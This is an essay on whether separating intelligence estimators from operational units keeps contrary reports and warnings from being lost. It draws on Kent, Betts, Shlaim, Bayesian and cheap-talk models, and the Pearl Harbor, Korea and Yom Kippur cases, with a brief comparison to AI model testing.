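# Separating intelligence assessment from operations: does it protect warnings from preconception?

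## What estimators, operational units and warnings are

In intelligence assessment, government analysts judge what incomplete, often secret information means and what is likely to happen next. Assessment differs from collection, which gathers the information through agents, intercepted signals, photographs and open sources. It also differs from operations, which are the military, diplomatic or covert actions a government takes based on what it believes. Since at least the 1940s, officials have argued about how closely the people who do these jobs should work together. Some say an army's own staff will interpret the evidence to suit the army's plans, so a separate office should judge the threat. Others reply that a separate office will know too little about operations, and have too little influence with the people who run them, to be of much use. Companies that develop AI, and the bodies that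 oversee them, now face a similar choice about who should test a model and judge the harm it could do.

An estimator is a person or office that judges what the evidence shows about a threat and how likely each possibility is. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) sets out the lecture notes of Sherman Kent, who for years directed the office that wrote national estimates for the US government. Kent sorted statements into those about known facts, those about things that somebody knows but the analyst does not (how many missiles a depot holds), and those about things that nobody can yet know (what a leader will decide next month). An estimate deals with the last two, adding reasoned conjecture to a base of fairly solid fact. Kent used "probable" to mean odds of three to one, which leaves one chance in four that the judgement is wrong. He noticed that readers,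 and after a while the writers too, forget this chance of error.

A warning is a judgement, delivered in time to act on, that a harmful event is likely or that its likelihood has changed. *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo's 1987 monograph drawing on thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, distinguishes tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures. A strategic warning need not call the event probable. Grabo thought that a judgement in early December 1941 giving even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. Kent added that a warning is complete only when the recipient hears it, believes it and acts on it, though he counted even calling colleagues together to discuss the danger as acting.

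An operational unit plans or carries out action, and its plans, budget or standing can come to depend on a particular belief being true. Imagine an army that keeps its main force on the northern frontier because its planners believe the neighbouring state lacks the equipment to bridge the river in the south. The army has based its war plan, its spending on northern fortifications and its generals' advice to the minister on this belief. If the belief is wrong, the army has to move its divisions, ask for new money and explain its mistake.

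A real dispute of this kind arose in Vietnam. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, a 1984 study of two American failures, observed that operational agencies tend to justify their own performance with overly optimistic reports. In 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau put communist strength at about 600,000 regulars and militia, while the American embassy and military command in Saigon supported a figure of 300,000. The higher figure suggested that the command's war of attrition was going worse than officials had thought. The gap does not prove bad faith, since the two sides also disagreed about whether the enemy had a militia from which it could draw new regulars.

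### Where a contrary report can disappear

Contrary data are reports that fit badly with the prevailing view, and filtering means losing them on the way to a decision. Suppose a railway clerk in the neighbouring state sees flatcars carrying bridge sections south at night.

The first danger lies in collection priorities. The clerk's handler works from a list of questions, all about the northern garrisons. Nobody asks about the southern line and the clerk does not bring it up, so no report is written and a later inquiry will find nothing about it in the files. Kitchens recounted that American reporting on Iran's internal politics had low priority until mid to late 1977, and that embassy officers had no direct meetings with religious leaders until March 1978, less than a year before the Shah fell. A congressional subcommittee concluded that long-standing American attitudes toward the Shah had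 held back collection.

If the clerk does mention the flatcars, an analyst has to interpret them. The neighbour's engineers hold an exercise every autumn, so the analyst reasonably files the report under exercises, and the next report goes into the same file. A real example appears in an essay by Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher of analysts, reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). The supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts in 1973 recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second. When that came, they chose not to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw a third, and by then the war had started.

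Drafting comes next. A junior analyst might write that the neighbour could cross the river this year. One colleague might think "could" too strong, another might want a sentence on the autumn exercises, and a senior reviewer might move the whole passage to an annex. Davis described how this happened to a CIA paper some months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Its author argued that the old obstacles no longer kept German reunification off the agenda. Well-informed colleagues each asked for small changes, and a senior reviewer then left almost none of the argument in the key judgements. No one suppressed the paper, but a reader would have had to search for its main point.

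A sound draft can still fail to reach decision-makers, for instance because it goes to the army's chief of staff, whose office chooses what the minister sees. In 1973, according to Davis, the chairman of the US intelligence agencies' warning committee was ready in two successive weeks to warn the agencies' leaders in his report. Each time he called in the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them, because they followed the region full time and he did not.

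Finally, Kent listed three ways an assessment can fail with its recipient: the recipient does not read it, reads it and disbelieves it, or believes it without really absorbing it. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, gave the example of an American estimate of October 1990 that correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up and that severe communal conflict would follow. It had little effect. Senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and disliked the conclusion. Earlier false alarms also make recipients less likely to believe a warning. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, so warnings that were valid when issued later looked false, and Grabo noted that the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

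Moving the estimators to a separate office could plausibly help with interpretation, drafting and delivery. It does less for collection, unless the new office can also set the collectors' questions, and it may not help at all if a minister does not believe what he reads. Its value therefore depends largely on the stage at which most warnings are lost, and specialists disagree about that. Grabo held that faulty analysis had caused most warning failures. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, mainly blamed the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and concluded that reorganisation cannot prevent failure.

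### Honest preconception and interest

The file doesn't show why the analyst recorded the flatcars as part of an exercise. The analyst may have sincerely believed it, after watching an exercise every autumn for ten years, or may have been influenced by knowing that the general who signs the promotion list had built the northern fortifications.

In a chapter on bias that the CIA (1999) published, Richards Heuer distinguished cognitive bias, which comes from the mind's unconscious shortcuts for handling information, from organisational bias and self-interest. He compared it to an optical illusion, which stays compelling even for someone who knows about it. A preconception is a belief that an analyst holds before new evidence arrives and uses to interpret it. Such beliefs are also much of what makes an expert worth employing. Davis pointed out that they give satisfactory answers most of the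 time, because events usually go on as before. They fail when the pattern breaks, and then the expert has more to unlearn. An analyst who had misjudged the events of 1989 told Davis of a "nearly perfect correlation" between colleagues' depth of expertise and the time they took to see what was happening. This is one participant's impression, and Davis warned that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments.

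Separating analysts from operations should reduce bias from self-interest more than bias from honest preconception. An analyst whose promotion doesn't depend on the general has one less motive for misreading the flatcars, but the ten autumns still shape what the analyst expects. In 1973, the CIA's analysts didn't depend on the Israeli army for their salaries or careers, yet they shared its assumption that Egypt would not attack before it had rebuilt its air force (part of what Israelis later called "the conception"). One reason was that the Israelis, who were closest to the scene, believed it.

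The two are harder to separate than this suggests. When analysts drafted the 1962 estimate on Soviet intentions in Cuba, they knew that President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring answer. In 2002, analysts preparing the estimate on Iraqi weapons knew that President Bush wanted emphasis on the threat. Davis wrote that analysts in such positions admit the pressure but deny that it affected them. He thought it often did, without their noticing. If he was right, interest may have shaped an estimate even when an inquiry finds no order to change the text.

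### The parts of separation

An assessment office's independence has at least four parts, though people often speak of it as one thing. The chain of command determines who can order an analyst to drop a judgement. Control of budget and promotion determines who can punish the analyst for making it. Access to raw data determines whether the office sees the clerk's own words or only the army's summary of them. The right to report directly to the top determines whether anyone can stop the result on its way up. Four imaginary offices in the country with the river show how an office can have some of these parts without the others.

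| Office | Outside the army's chain of command | Budget and promotions outside the army | Raw data without the army's permission | Direct report to the head of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence branch of the army command | No | No | Yes | No |
| National centre staffed by officers on loan from the army | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian office that works from army summaries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
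| Research bureau inside the foreign ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The civilian office looks the most independent on an organisation chart, but it relies on the army's summary and would not learn of the flatcars if the summary left them out. The officers on loan would see the report and could take it to the head of government, but they return to the army in two years. Career concerns have affected intelligence work in practice. Betts recorded that American military promotion standards had penalised intelligence officers, so able officers avoided the work. The service intelligence agencies had corrected this by the early 1970s, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is separate from the individual services, had not.

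Estimators also need to know what their own forces are doing. Grabo explained that an adversary's sudden alert may be a response to a move by one's own army, and an analyst who has not heard of that move can mistake a defensive step for an offensive one. Operators have this information, and a disadvantage of separation is that an office that has cut its ties with them may lose it.

Distance from operators is also different from distance from policy-makers, the ministers and senior officials who decide what to do. An office can be separate from the generals and still work closely with the minister. Kent believed in 1949 that too much distance from policy-makers did more harm than too little, and his later lectures described harm from both. He said that warnings failed because officials distrusted analysts they hardly knew and suspected them of warning too often to protect themselves. Judgements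 about an adversary's intentions failed because analysts and officials thought too much alike. In September 1962 the American agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not place offensive weapons in Cuba. Kent later asked the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union what they had believed at the time, and all four had agreed with the estimate. John McCone, the head of the CIA, was the notable doubter, but he was away when the agencies produced the estimate and had only intuition to support his view.

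Policy-makers can come to depend on a particular view of a situation, just as an army can. American policy on Iran rested on the Shah's survival, so analysts had no incentive to question it, Kitchens reported. Reporting directly to the top protects an estimator from the generals, but in that situation it means reporting to the person with the most to lose from a contrary assessment.

### Why failures dominate the record

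The evidence on whether separation protects contrary data includes theories of bias and incentives (some of them formal models), official inquiries into failed warnings, and the later histories of services that changed their structure. It also includes a few cases in which separate staffs read the same evidence and reached different answers, and experiments on how assigned roles or payments shift people's judgement.

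The historical part of this record overrepresents failures, because governments set up inquiries after surprise attacks and seldom after quiet years. As Grabo put it, "A non-event attracts no attention." A successful warning may even look like a mistake, because the prediction appears false if the enemy calls off the attack after losing surprise. Riehle reported that the commander of Estonia's forces told his intelligence chief in 2018 that failure was written into the job description, since a warning that deterred an attack would look as wrong as a failure to warn of one. Investigators also have more information than the analysts had time to read, and they know the outcome, which makes the right report easier to pick out.

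Attempts to count successes as well as failures are rare. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It rated 25 as correct, eight as not yet proved incorrect and three as wrong. The tally covered only written judgements, so it left out the committee's complete failure to warn of the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950. The CIA tried to work out a similar "batting average" for its estimates in the 1950s, but one of the officials involved concluded that it was impossible. A later study of a Canadian assessment unit found low error rates (5% for missed events and 7% for false alarms), though only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough to score.

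A declassified American review from 2016 comes closer to comparing offices. Its reviewers judged 87% of the intelligence community's forecasts accurate, against about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence, which belongs to a fighting service. Advocates of separation would expect a gap in that direction, but the reviewers also found 45% of the judgements unclear, and the naval office may have had harder questions.

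Raw accuracy can mislead. Betts repeated a story about a British Foreign Office official who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice. Dissenters' successes can mislead too. Grabo believed that in probably every warning failure somebody was right but did not get a proper hearing, and that more often than not the minority was right. That may well be true of the failures, but nobody has counted the minorities who predicted attacks that never came.

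## Theories of why separation helps and what it cannot fix

The historical record shows only roughly how much a separate assessment office helps, and scholars have also used theory to study the question. They have asked how organisations lose reports, why people keep beliefs despite evidence against them, and when a leader can trust an adviser who wants a particular decision.

### Kent's case for distance and Kendall's reply

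Sherman Kent argued for keeping intelligence assessment separate after seeing his own assessment office broken up. During the Second World War he worked in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. Davis recounts in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that in 1945 the branch's 1,500 staff moved to the State Department, which then scattered them among its regional policy bureaus. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949.

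*The Content of Intelligence*, a condensed version of the book, gives Kent's account of what goes wrong when estimators work inside the units they serve. Operational chiefs borrow the ablest analysts for other jobs, and those analysts find it hard to return. The rest spend their days on small urgent questions and have no long stretches left for research. Analysts scattered across bureaus also stop comparing conclusions with each other. Kent thought good administration could limit this damage, but he saw no administrative cure for a further problem. It begins when people who have to get something done settle on a course of action before they know all the relevant facts. They start to call their solution a "view" or a "position". After some time and opposition it becomes policy, and an analyst who works for the group will sooner or later end up arguing for it.

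Kent therefore wanted estimators to have their own administration, while both sides did everything they could to learn about each other's work. He quoted the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had proposed in 1922 that the staff who investigate and the staff who execute should have separate heads, recruitment and, if possible, funds, so that neither had an interest in the other's success. Recruitment matters because a separate office that hires all its analysts from the army will probably start with the army's beliefs. Kent also insisted on guidance, meaning that estimators should know what the users of their work intended to do. Likewise, a road contractor cannot estimate the cost of a road until the customer explains which places it must connect and how heavy the traffic will be.

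Kent acknowledged that analysts can take sides even when they have their own administration. He pointed out that supposedly objective analysts, working from much the same material, had divided into supporters of Mihailović and supporters of Tito, the leaders of rival resistance movements in wartime Yugoslavia. He reasoned that analysts would take sides more often under a chief who has a plan to defend. This is plausible, but Kent based it on human nature and did not compare separate staffs with absorbed ones. It is also somewhat unclear whether he thought too much distance was worse than too little, because the condensed version, unlike the 1949 book, ranks too much distance as the lesser danger.

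Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly headed Latin American research at the CIA and its predecessor, replied in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), a review of Kent's book. He agreed that estimators needed guidance and were not getting it on the largest decisions, but he objected that Kent's analysts would treat the future as already fixed and try to tell the planners what it held. Kendall thought leaders needed contingent predictions rather than absolute ones. An absolute prediction might state that General de Gaulle will come to power in six months, while a contingent one would name the factors that will decide whether he does and explain how outsiders could influence them.

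An absolute warning to the country with the river would be that the neighbour will cross in October. A contingent warning would be that the neighbour will probably cross if the southern bank stays unguarded, but probably won't if two divisions move there. Only an analyst who knows which divisions the army can spare could write the contingent warning. If the divisions move and no attack follows, the contingent warning may still have been right, while the absolute one looks like a false alarm.

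Kendall thought that separation itself kept some information out of intelligence reports. Kent's analysts had to avoid domestic matters, and officials counted alternatives to current American policy as domestic matters, so the reports never discussed them. Kendall wanted analysts to inform elected leaders directly and take domestic politics into account. An essay in War on the Rocks presents Kent and Kendall as the two voices that defined the postwar argument over American intelligence, but Davis found too little evidence to conclude that the two had a real debate, and he doubted that many officials sided with Kendall. Kendall's approach would probably make leaders more likely to read a warning, but it offers less protection when the analyst has come to share the leader's hopes, which was Kent's worry.

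### How organisations lose reports

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by Wohlstetter, a historian at the American research organisation RAND, described in more detail how warnings get lost. She used "signals" for evidence that points to what the enemy will actually do and "noise" for the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 several American agencies each held some of the signals, but nobody at the centre put them together. Some signals were hard to pick out among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucratic routine delayed others, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them.

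This can happen without any analyst meaning to mislead. A central office that receives every agency's reports could bring the signals together, but it would also receive all the noise. Wohlstetter, quoted in Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), also observed that an analyst who tries out unpopular hypotheses may lose his reputation for soundness, because people judge soundness partly by agreement with the hypothesis behind current departmental policy. Having people outside the department control promotions would reduce that risk.

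In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), the sociologist Harold Wilensky argued that hierarchy and specialisation generally distort information. Subordinates depend on their superiors for promotion, so they report what they think their superiors want to hear. Specialised units guard what they know and see little of the whole. A note in Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* gives an example of the pressure of rank, taken from David Halberstam's history of the Vietnam War. President Kennedy had begun to doubt the optimistic reports from Saigon and sent the American commander there, General Paul Harkins, a list of specific questions. Harkins's superior, General Maxwell Taylor, told him by cable which questions to answer and how. Harkins's reply reflected the debate in Washington rather than the situation in Saigon.

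Specialisation can do similar damage without any pressure from above. In *The Content of Intelligence*, Kent told of a country that gave another country's military staff a description of the airfields in one of its colonies. Some already existed, some were about to be built, and others had to wait until somebody bought the land. The first report kept these distinctions and named its source. A second office left out the source and the detail about the land. A third copied the airfields onto printed cards that had no box for their condition. A fourth drew maps from the cards, guessed the length of the runways from the size of the plots, and marked runways of at least 7,000 feet at about 48 airfields that nobody ever completed. Nothing in Kent's account suggests that anyone in these offices gained from the mistake. A separate assessment office adds another such handover unless it can read the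 original reports.

Wilensky did not think moving the experts to the top would solve the problem. A few experts near the leader have too much to read and lose touch with events, while experts scattered through many units compete with one another and delay decisions. He also expected good arrangements to decay. In a passage quoted by Betts in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he wrote that the demands of authority, departmental rivalry and established doctrine prevail in the long run in organisations devoted to anything other than knowledge. He exempted institutions devoted entirely to scholarship. Kent wanted a staff of scholars, but they would work for a government and compete for its money and attention, so the exemption probably does not cover them.

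The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1972 article, *The Self-Evaluating Organization*, gives reasons to doubt that an operational unit can check its own beliefs, even if its chiefs value honesty. An organisation that truly evaluated itself would keep asking whether its aims still made sense, and would give up any programme that failed the test. But organisations need commitment and stability. Staff build careers around existing programmes, and it is hard to run a programme well while constantly preparing to abolish it. Wildavsky concluded that evaluation and organisation are partly incompatible. His argument supports giving evaluation to people who do not run the programme. It also suggests that those who do run it will see the evaluators as a threat and have a reason to withhold information from them.

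### Beliefs that survive contrary reports

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, studied what happens when a report does arrive but the reader already has a view. In work published between 1968 and 1976, he argued that people fit new information into what they already believe, and that this is often sensible because most reports are ambiguous and a reader with no expectations could make little of them. But a belief can last long after the evidence has turned against it, especially when contrary reports arrive one at a time and each is small enough to explain away.

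Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* describes an example from Jervis's review of American analysis before the Iranian revolution. Analysts expected the Shah to respond forcefully to protesters. When he did not, they took his inaction as a sign that the protesters were not very powerful. They would presumably have found a crackdown reassuring too, as proof of the Shah's strength.

Shlaim used a distinction by the political scientist Klaus Knorr to explain why more information may not prevent surprise. In a technical surprise, the enemy hides something that would have fitted the analysts' expectations. In a behavioural surprise, the enemy does something the analysts did not expect. Shlaim classed the attack of October 1973 as behavioural because Israeli expectations, once realistic, had gone out of date. Better collection can reveal hidden forces, but it helps less when an analyst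 has already decided that the enemy will not use them.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes it possible to compare the damage from lost reports with the damage from a mistaken starting belief. Suppose that before any reports arrive, an analyst thinks there is a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that the neighbour will attack across the river this autumn. A report then arrives that is three times as likely to appear if the neighbour is preparing an attack as if it is only holding an exercise. The analyst multiplies the odds by three and gets 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. An exercise is still much more likely. After six independent reports of the same strength, the odds are 729 to 19, a probability of about 97%.

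Suppose that the army's analysts explain away four of the six reports. They then multiply the odds by only nine, which gives 9 to 19, or about 32%. A separate staff with no war plan to defend counts all six. But its members all firmly believe that the neighbour cannot bridge the river, so they start from a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The six reports raise those odds to 729 to 999, or about 42%.

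| Staff | Starting probability | Reports counted | Final probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, moderate starting belief | 5% | 6 | 97% |
| Explains away four reports | 5% | 2 | 32% |
| Reads everything, shares the conviction | 0.1% | 6 | 42% |
| Explains away four reports and shares the conviction | 0.1% | 2 | 0.9% |

Separation can prevent the loss of the four reports. A staff with both faults would put the chance of attack below 1%, while a separate staff would put it at 42%. That is enough to justify precautions, and well above the 10% that Grabo thought would probably have been enough at Pearl Harbor. But separation does not correct the shared starting belief, which sets the separate staff back by the equivalent of between three and four reports. The staff would need ten reports to pass 97%, so if one arrives each week, the full warning comes a month late. If an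 analyst starts by putting the chance of attack at zero, no number of reports will change that estimate.

The same arithmetic illustrates Jervis's point about reports that arrive one at a time. If an analyst judges each report alone, decides that it probably refers to an exercise, and resets the estimate to 5% before reading the next, the estimate never rises above 14%, however many reports come in.

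The 97% figure depends on the six reports being independent. If four of them repeat the other two, the analyst has only two pieces of evidence, and the right figure is 32%. Army analysts who set four reports aside may be filtering them, or they may know the sources well enough to see that the reports share an origin. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models an analyst's choice between warning now and waiting to learn more, allows for both independent and correlated signals. A separate office that knows nothing about the sources could count one rumour six times and report 97% when the evidence supports only 14%.

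### Why a minister discounts a biased adviser

In the example so far, the analysts have reported what they believe. An adviser with an interest in the decision may not do so, and a sensible minister allows for that. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can still communicate. In their model, only the adviser knows the truth. He faces no direct penalty for what he says, the decision-maker cannot check it, and both know how far their wishes differ.

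Suppose a general knows the size of the threat in the south as a number between 0 and 1, and the minister considers every value equally likely. The minister wants a response that matches the threat. The general wants one that is lower by a fixed amount, the bias *b*, because a strong response would take divisions from the north. Each man's loss grows with the square of the distance between the response he wants and the one the minister chooses. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. If the minister believed every figure he heard, the general would understate the threat. The minister would learn to add something, the general would take off more, and the minister could no longer learn the size of the threat from exact figures.

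Broad categories can still work, because reporting the wrong category would change the minister's response by more than the general wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the general can convey at most three levels of threat. "Low" covers 0 to 0.53, "medium" covers 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" covers the rest. The minister sets his response at the middle of the reported range. If the true threat is 0.90, the general would like a response of 0.85. Saying "high" gets him 0.93 and saying "medium" gets him 0.70, so he says "high". With a bias of 0.25, the expression already reaches 1 for two messages, so the general sends the same message whatever he knows and the minister learns nothing from it.

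The minister learns a lot when a general who dislikes raising alarms raises one, but the same general's "low", the widest category, covers more than half of all possible threats. Information is lost even though nobody has suppressed a report or edited a draft. Giving the judgement to someone with less at stake helps, since a bias of 0.01 allows seven messages. But an office whose budget grows after every alarm is biased in the other direction, and replacing the general with that office may gain the minister very little.

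The model is less useful for honest preconception. A general who wrongly but sincerely believes that nobody can bridge the river will pass on his mistake without shading his report. Also, *b* measures the gap between the adviser and the decision-maker, not between the adviser and the truth. If the minister has staked his career on the northern fortifications, he wants a weaker response than an impartial estimator would, and he will discount the estimator's alarms. The general, who shares his wishes, could speak to him more freely. Separating estimators from the army therefore helps most when the minister has no preferred answer.

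### Can institutions reduce surprise?

Betts doubted that ministers are often so open-minded. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argued against relying on reorganisation because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms tend to waste away. Each reform also creates new problems. Giving several agencies an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who is not an expert struggles to choose between experts who disagree. It also gives leaders more to read. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

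Leaders cannot escape this by relying on raw reports. In October 1973, people disregarded warning signs because finished analysis contradicted them. But Betts noted that leaders' habit of reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis contributed to the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. A rule adopted after 1973 telling leaders to rely on raw reports could have made that failure more likely.

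Dujmovic's (2007) review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, shows that Betts kept to this view for three decades. He still held that failures occur more often among the users of intelligence than among its producers, and that better analytic procedures bring only marginal gains. When an American commission proposed in 2005 more centres to bring analysis together, he objected that they would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

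Shlaim blamed the structure of Israeli intelligence more than Betts did. In 1973 only one body evaluated intelligence for the Israeli government, and Shlaim thought this monopoly was largely responsible for narrow and dogmatic estimates. He also proposed four safeguards for analysts. They should state their assumptions as openly as possible, so that they notice when a report contradicts one. They should be suspicious when several unconnected reasons all support the same conclusion, because this may reflect a wish for consistency rather than strong evidence. They should keep revising their expectations and try to see the military balance as the adversary sees it. They should also test the same reports against several hypotheses, including unpopular ones.

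In the river example, the analysts would have to write down that they consider an attack almost impossible because the neighbour cannot bridge the river. The report of flatcars carrying bridge sections would then contradict a stated assumption. These safeguards deal with the mistaken starting belief, which separation leaves in place. But an army staff could adopt all four without a separate office. If Wildavsky was right, the hard part would be getting the army to keep using them after they produced an answer its general disliked.

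Shlaim also took up the psychologist Joseph de Rivera's proposal that an organisation should always assign a group to argue the opposing case, a role psychologists have since tested in experiments. De Rivera wanted the group to be competent people who identified with the organisation and were trusted by its leaders. They would have access to the leaders and the authority to make them state the assumptions behind a policy. This is almost the reverse of Lippmann's advice that investigators should have no interest in the success of the people who carry out the policy. Insiders are more likely to get a hearing, but also more likely to share the belief they are supposed to question.

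Betts and Shlaim disagreed less than their different emphases suggest. Shlaim claimed only that institutions could make surprise less frequent, so he could accept that some failures are inevitable. According to Dujmovic, Betts later favoured an institutional change of his own, in which every major estimate would include the view of a generalist, known for exceptional thinking, who would argue that the usual pattern might break. They differed about how much reform could achieve, and neither had the counts of successes and failures needed to settle the question.

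Betts's emphasis on leaders may also reflect which evidence survives. Historians can find a correct estimate in the files even if a minister dismissed it, but they cannot find a report that nobody collected. They are therefore likely to undercount the cases where warnings are lost early in the intelligence process, including some that separation might prevent.

Betts answered Shlaim's argument about monopoly more directly. The Israeli commission of inquiry into the 1973 war recommended several changes, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts matched each proposal with something the United States had already tried, and American agencies had also failed to foresee the war. This counts against the idea that having several agencies is enough, but it is a weak test of independent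 assessment because the American analysts had relied heavily on Israeli judgement. In the river example, they would resemble a second staff that reads the same reports and starts from the same 0.1%.

Betts also pointed to a false alarm in May 1973, when the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it later did in October. The false alarm damaged the credibility of the chief of staff, David Elazar, when he later challenged the intelligence officers, and he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right. Kent had worried about commanders who would not listen to their estimators, but in this case the commander had more doubts than the estimators did.

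Shlaim himself saw a danger in the proposal for an adviser to the prime minister. In a note to *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, he recalled that Walt Rostow, President Johnson's special assistant, had screened the information that reached the president and kept experts who doubted the Vietnam War away from the White House. Rostow had strong views about the war even though he commanded no troops and had no army budget to defend.

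## Inquiries into three failed warnings: Pearl Harbor, Korea and Yom Kippur

Official inquiries let us follow individual reports from the people who collected them to the people who could have acted on them. Between 1941 and 1946 the United States held nine inquiries into the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and Israel appointed a commission after Egypt and Syria attacked it in October 1973. Nobody held a comparable inquiry into China's intervention in Korea in 1950, but many of the American estimates survive. The three cases also differ in how separate the intelligence estimators were from operations. In 1941 the US Navy's planners had taken over part of the estimators' job. In Korea the estimators served the commander whose offensive depended on their estimates, and in Israel they already worked apart from the combat commands.

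### Pearl Harbor: the planners take over the estimate

In 1941 the heads of the US Navy's Office of Naval Intelligence and War Plans Division both answered to the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Harold Stark. Commander Arthur McCollum ran the intelligence office's Far Eastern Section. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a later Navy inquiry's report, his section received reports from naval attachés, port observers, the fleets and the State Department, as well as Japanese diplomatic messages decoded by the Army and Navy. Richmond Kelly Turner, soon to be a rear admiral, took over War Plans in October 1940. His division wrote the plans for a war with Japan.

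The two offices disagreed about which of them should tell the fleets what Japan was likely to do. In February 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, asked Stark to decide whether intelligence or operations was responsible for keeping him informed. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, quotes his letter. Stark replied that naval intelligence knew its responsibilities. Later that year, the director of naval intelligence, Alan Kirk, appealed to Stark against Turner's claims. Stark sided with Turner and ruled that War Plans would judge Japanese intentions, using information that naval intelligence supplied.

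Nobody wrote the ruling down, and the officers understood it differently. *Planning for War With Germany or Japan or Both*, a chapter of a biography of Turner that mostly takes his side, sets out their versions. Turner thought that Stark had only interpreted the existing instructions. Kirk and his successor, Theodore Wilkinson, believed that they had to consult War Plans before sending anything that might prompt a fleet to act. McCollum believed that War Plans had taken over all evaluation. Many of his colleagues agreed, resented the change and cooperated less. In late October naval intelligence stopped writing its daily strategic estimates, perhaps because its officers had realised that nobody senior paid attention to them. Turner still thought the intelligence office was responsible for sending information to the fleets, and he later testified that his own division never did so. Each office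 could therefore assume that the other would keep Kimmel informed.

In the first days of December, McCollum drafted a message to alert Kimmel to the danger of imminent war and took it to the office of Turner, who outranked him. Turner's division marked it up heavily, and McCollum's own director, Wilkinson, did not send it. Turner later testified that McCollum tore up the draft himself, while McCollum testified that he returned it to Wilkinson's desk, where it lay until it disappeared. Neither described an order to suppress the warning.

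The loss may have mattered less than it seems, because Stark had already sent Kimmel a warning, which Turner had prepared, on 27 November. The text in *The War Warning of November 27th* told commanders to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days and named possible targets in South-East Asia, including the Philippines and Borneo, but did not mention Hawaii. McCollum's draft also concerned the general danger of war, so Kimmel probably lost a second general warning rather than the specific one he needed.

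Naval intelligence did not predict an attack on Hawaii either. Wilkinson testified that until 7 December he expected Japan to keep expanding step by step without attacking any American territory. On 6 December he told Turner that Turner was "mistaken" to expect an attack on an American target. That evening Wilkinson read most of Japan's final diplomatic message to Washington and found nothing particularly alarming in it. After reading the last part the next morning, he advised Stark to notify the fleet, but he was thinking of fighting in the South China Sea.

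Turner had been more alarmed. When President Roosevelt restricted trade with Japan in July, Turner concluded that war with the United States was certain. His superiors repeatedly softened his drafts. In October he wrote of a "distinct probability" that Japan would attack Britain and the United States, and they changed this to a possibility. Roosevelt made a similar change to a message of 25 November. Under the theory of interest, the planners should have played down the danger and the intelligence officers should have insisted on it. The heads of the two offices did the reverse, and officials above them both removed the strongest wording.

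Turner's record does not show that planners make better estimators, though. In the summer of 1941 he expected Japan to attack Siberia in August. He had also drafted a letter that January, signed by Navy Secretary Frank Knox, saying that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1945 he testified that in early December he had put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at about 50-50, but the final versions of the messages he drafted for the fleet did not include that judgement. According to testimony quoted in *Critical Period*, part of another inquiry's report, Knox said when he reached Hawaii a few days after the attack that nobody in Washington had expected it, "even Kelly Turner". That makes Turner's 1945 claim harder to accept.

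The evidence that pointed most directly to Hawaii never reached Kimmel. In a message of 15 November, Tokyo asked its agents to report on the ships in Pearl Harbor at least twice a week and to take extra care over secrecy. American translators finished the message on 3 December, but no senior officer in Washington recognised its importance. The services limited the circulation of decoded messages so that Japan would not learn that they could read its codes. Stark asked three times whether Kimmel could read Japanese diplomatic traffic, and each time Turner checked with the director of naval communications and wrongly reported that he could. The unit at Pearl Harbor had orders to concentrate on Japanese naval signals and decoded no diplomatic messages. The director later said that he had thought Turner was asking about a different kind of radio intelligence.

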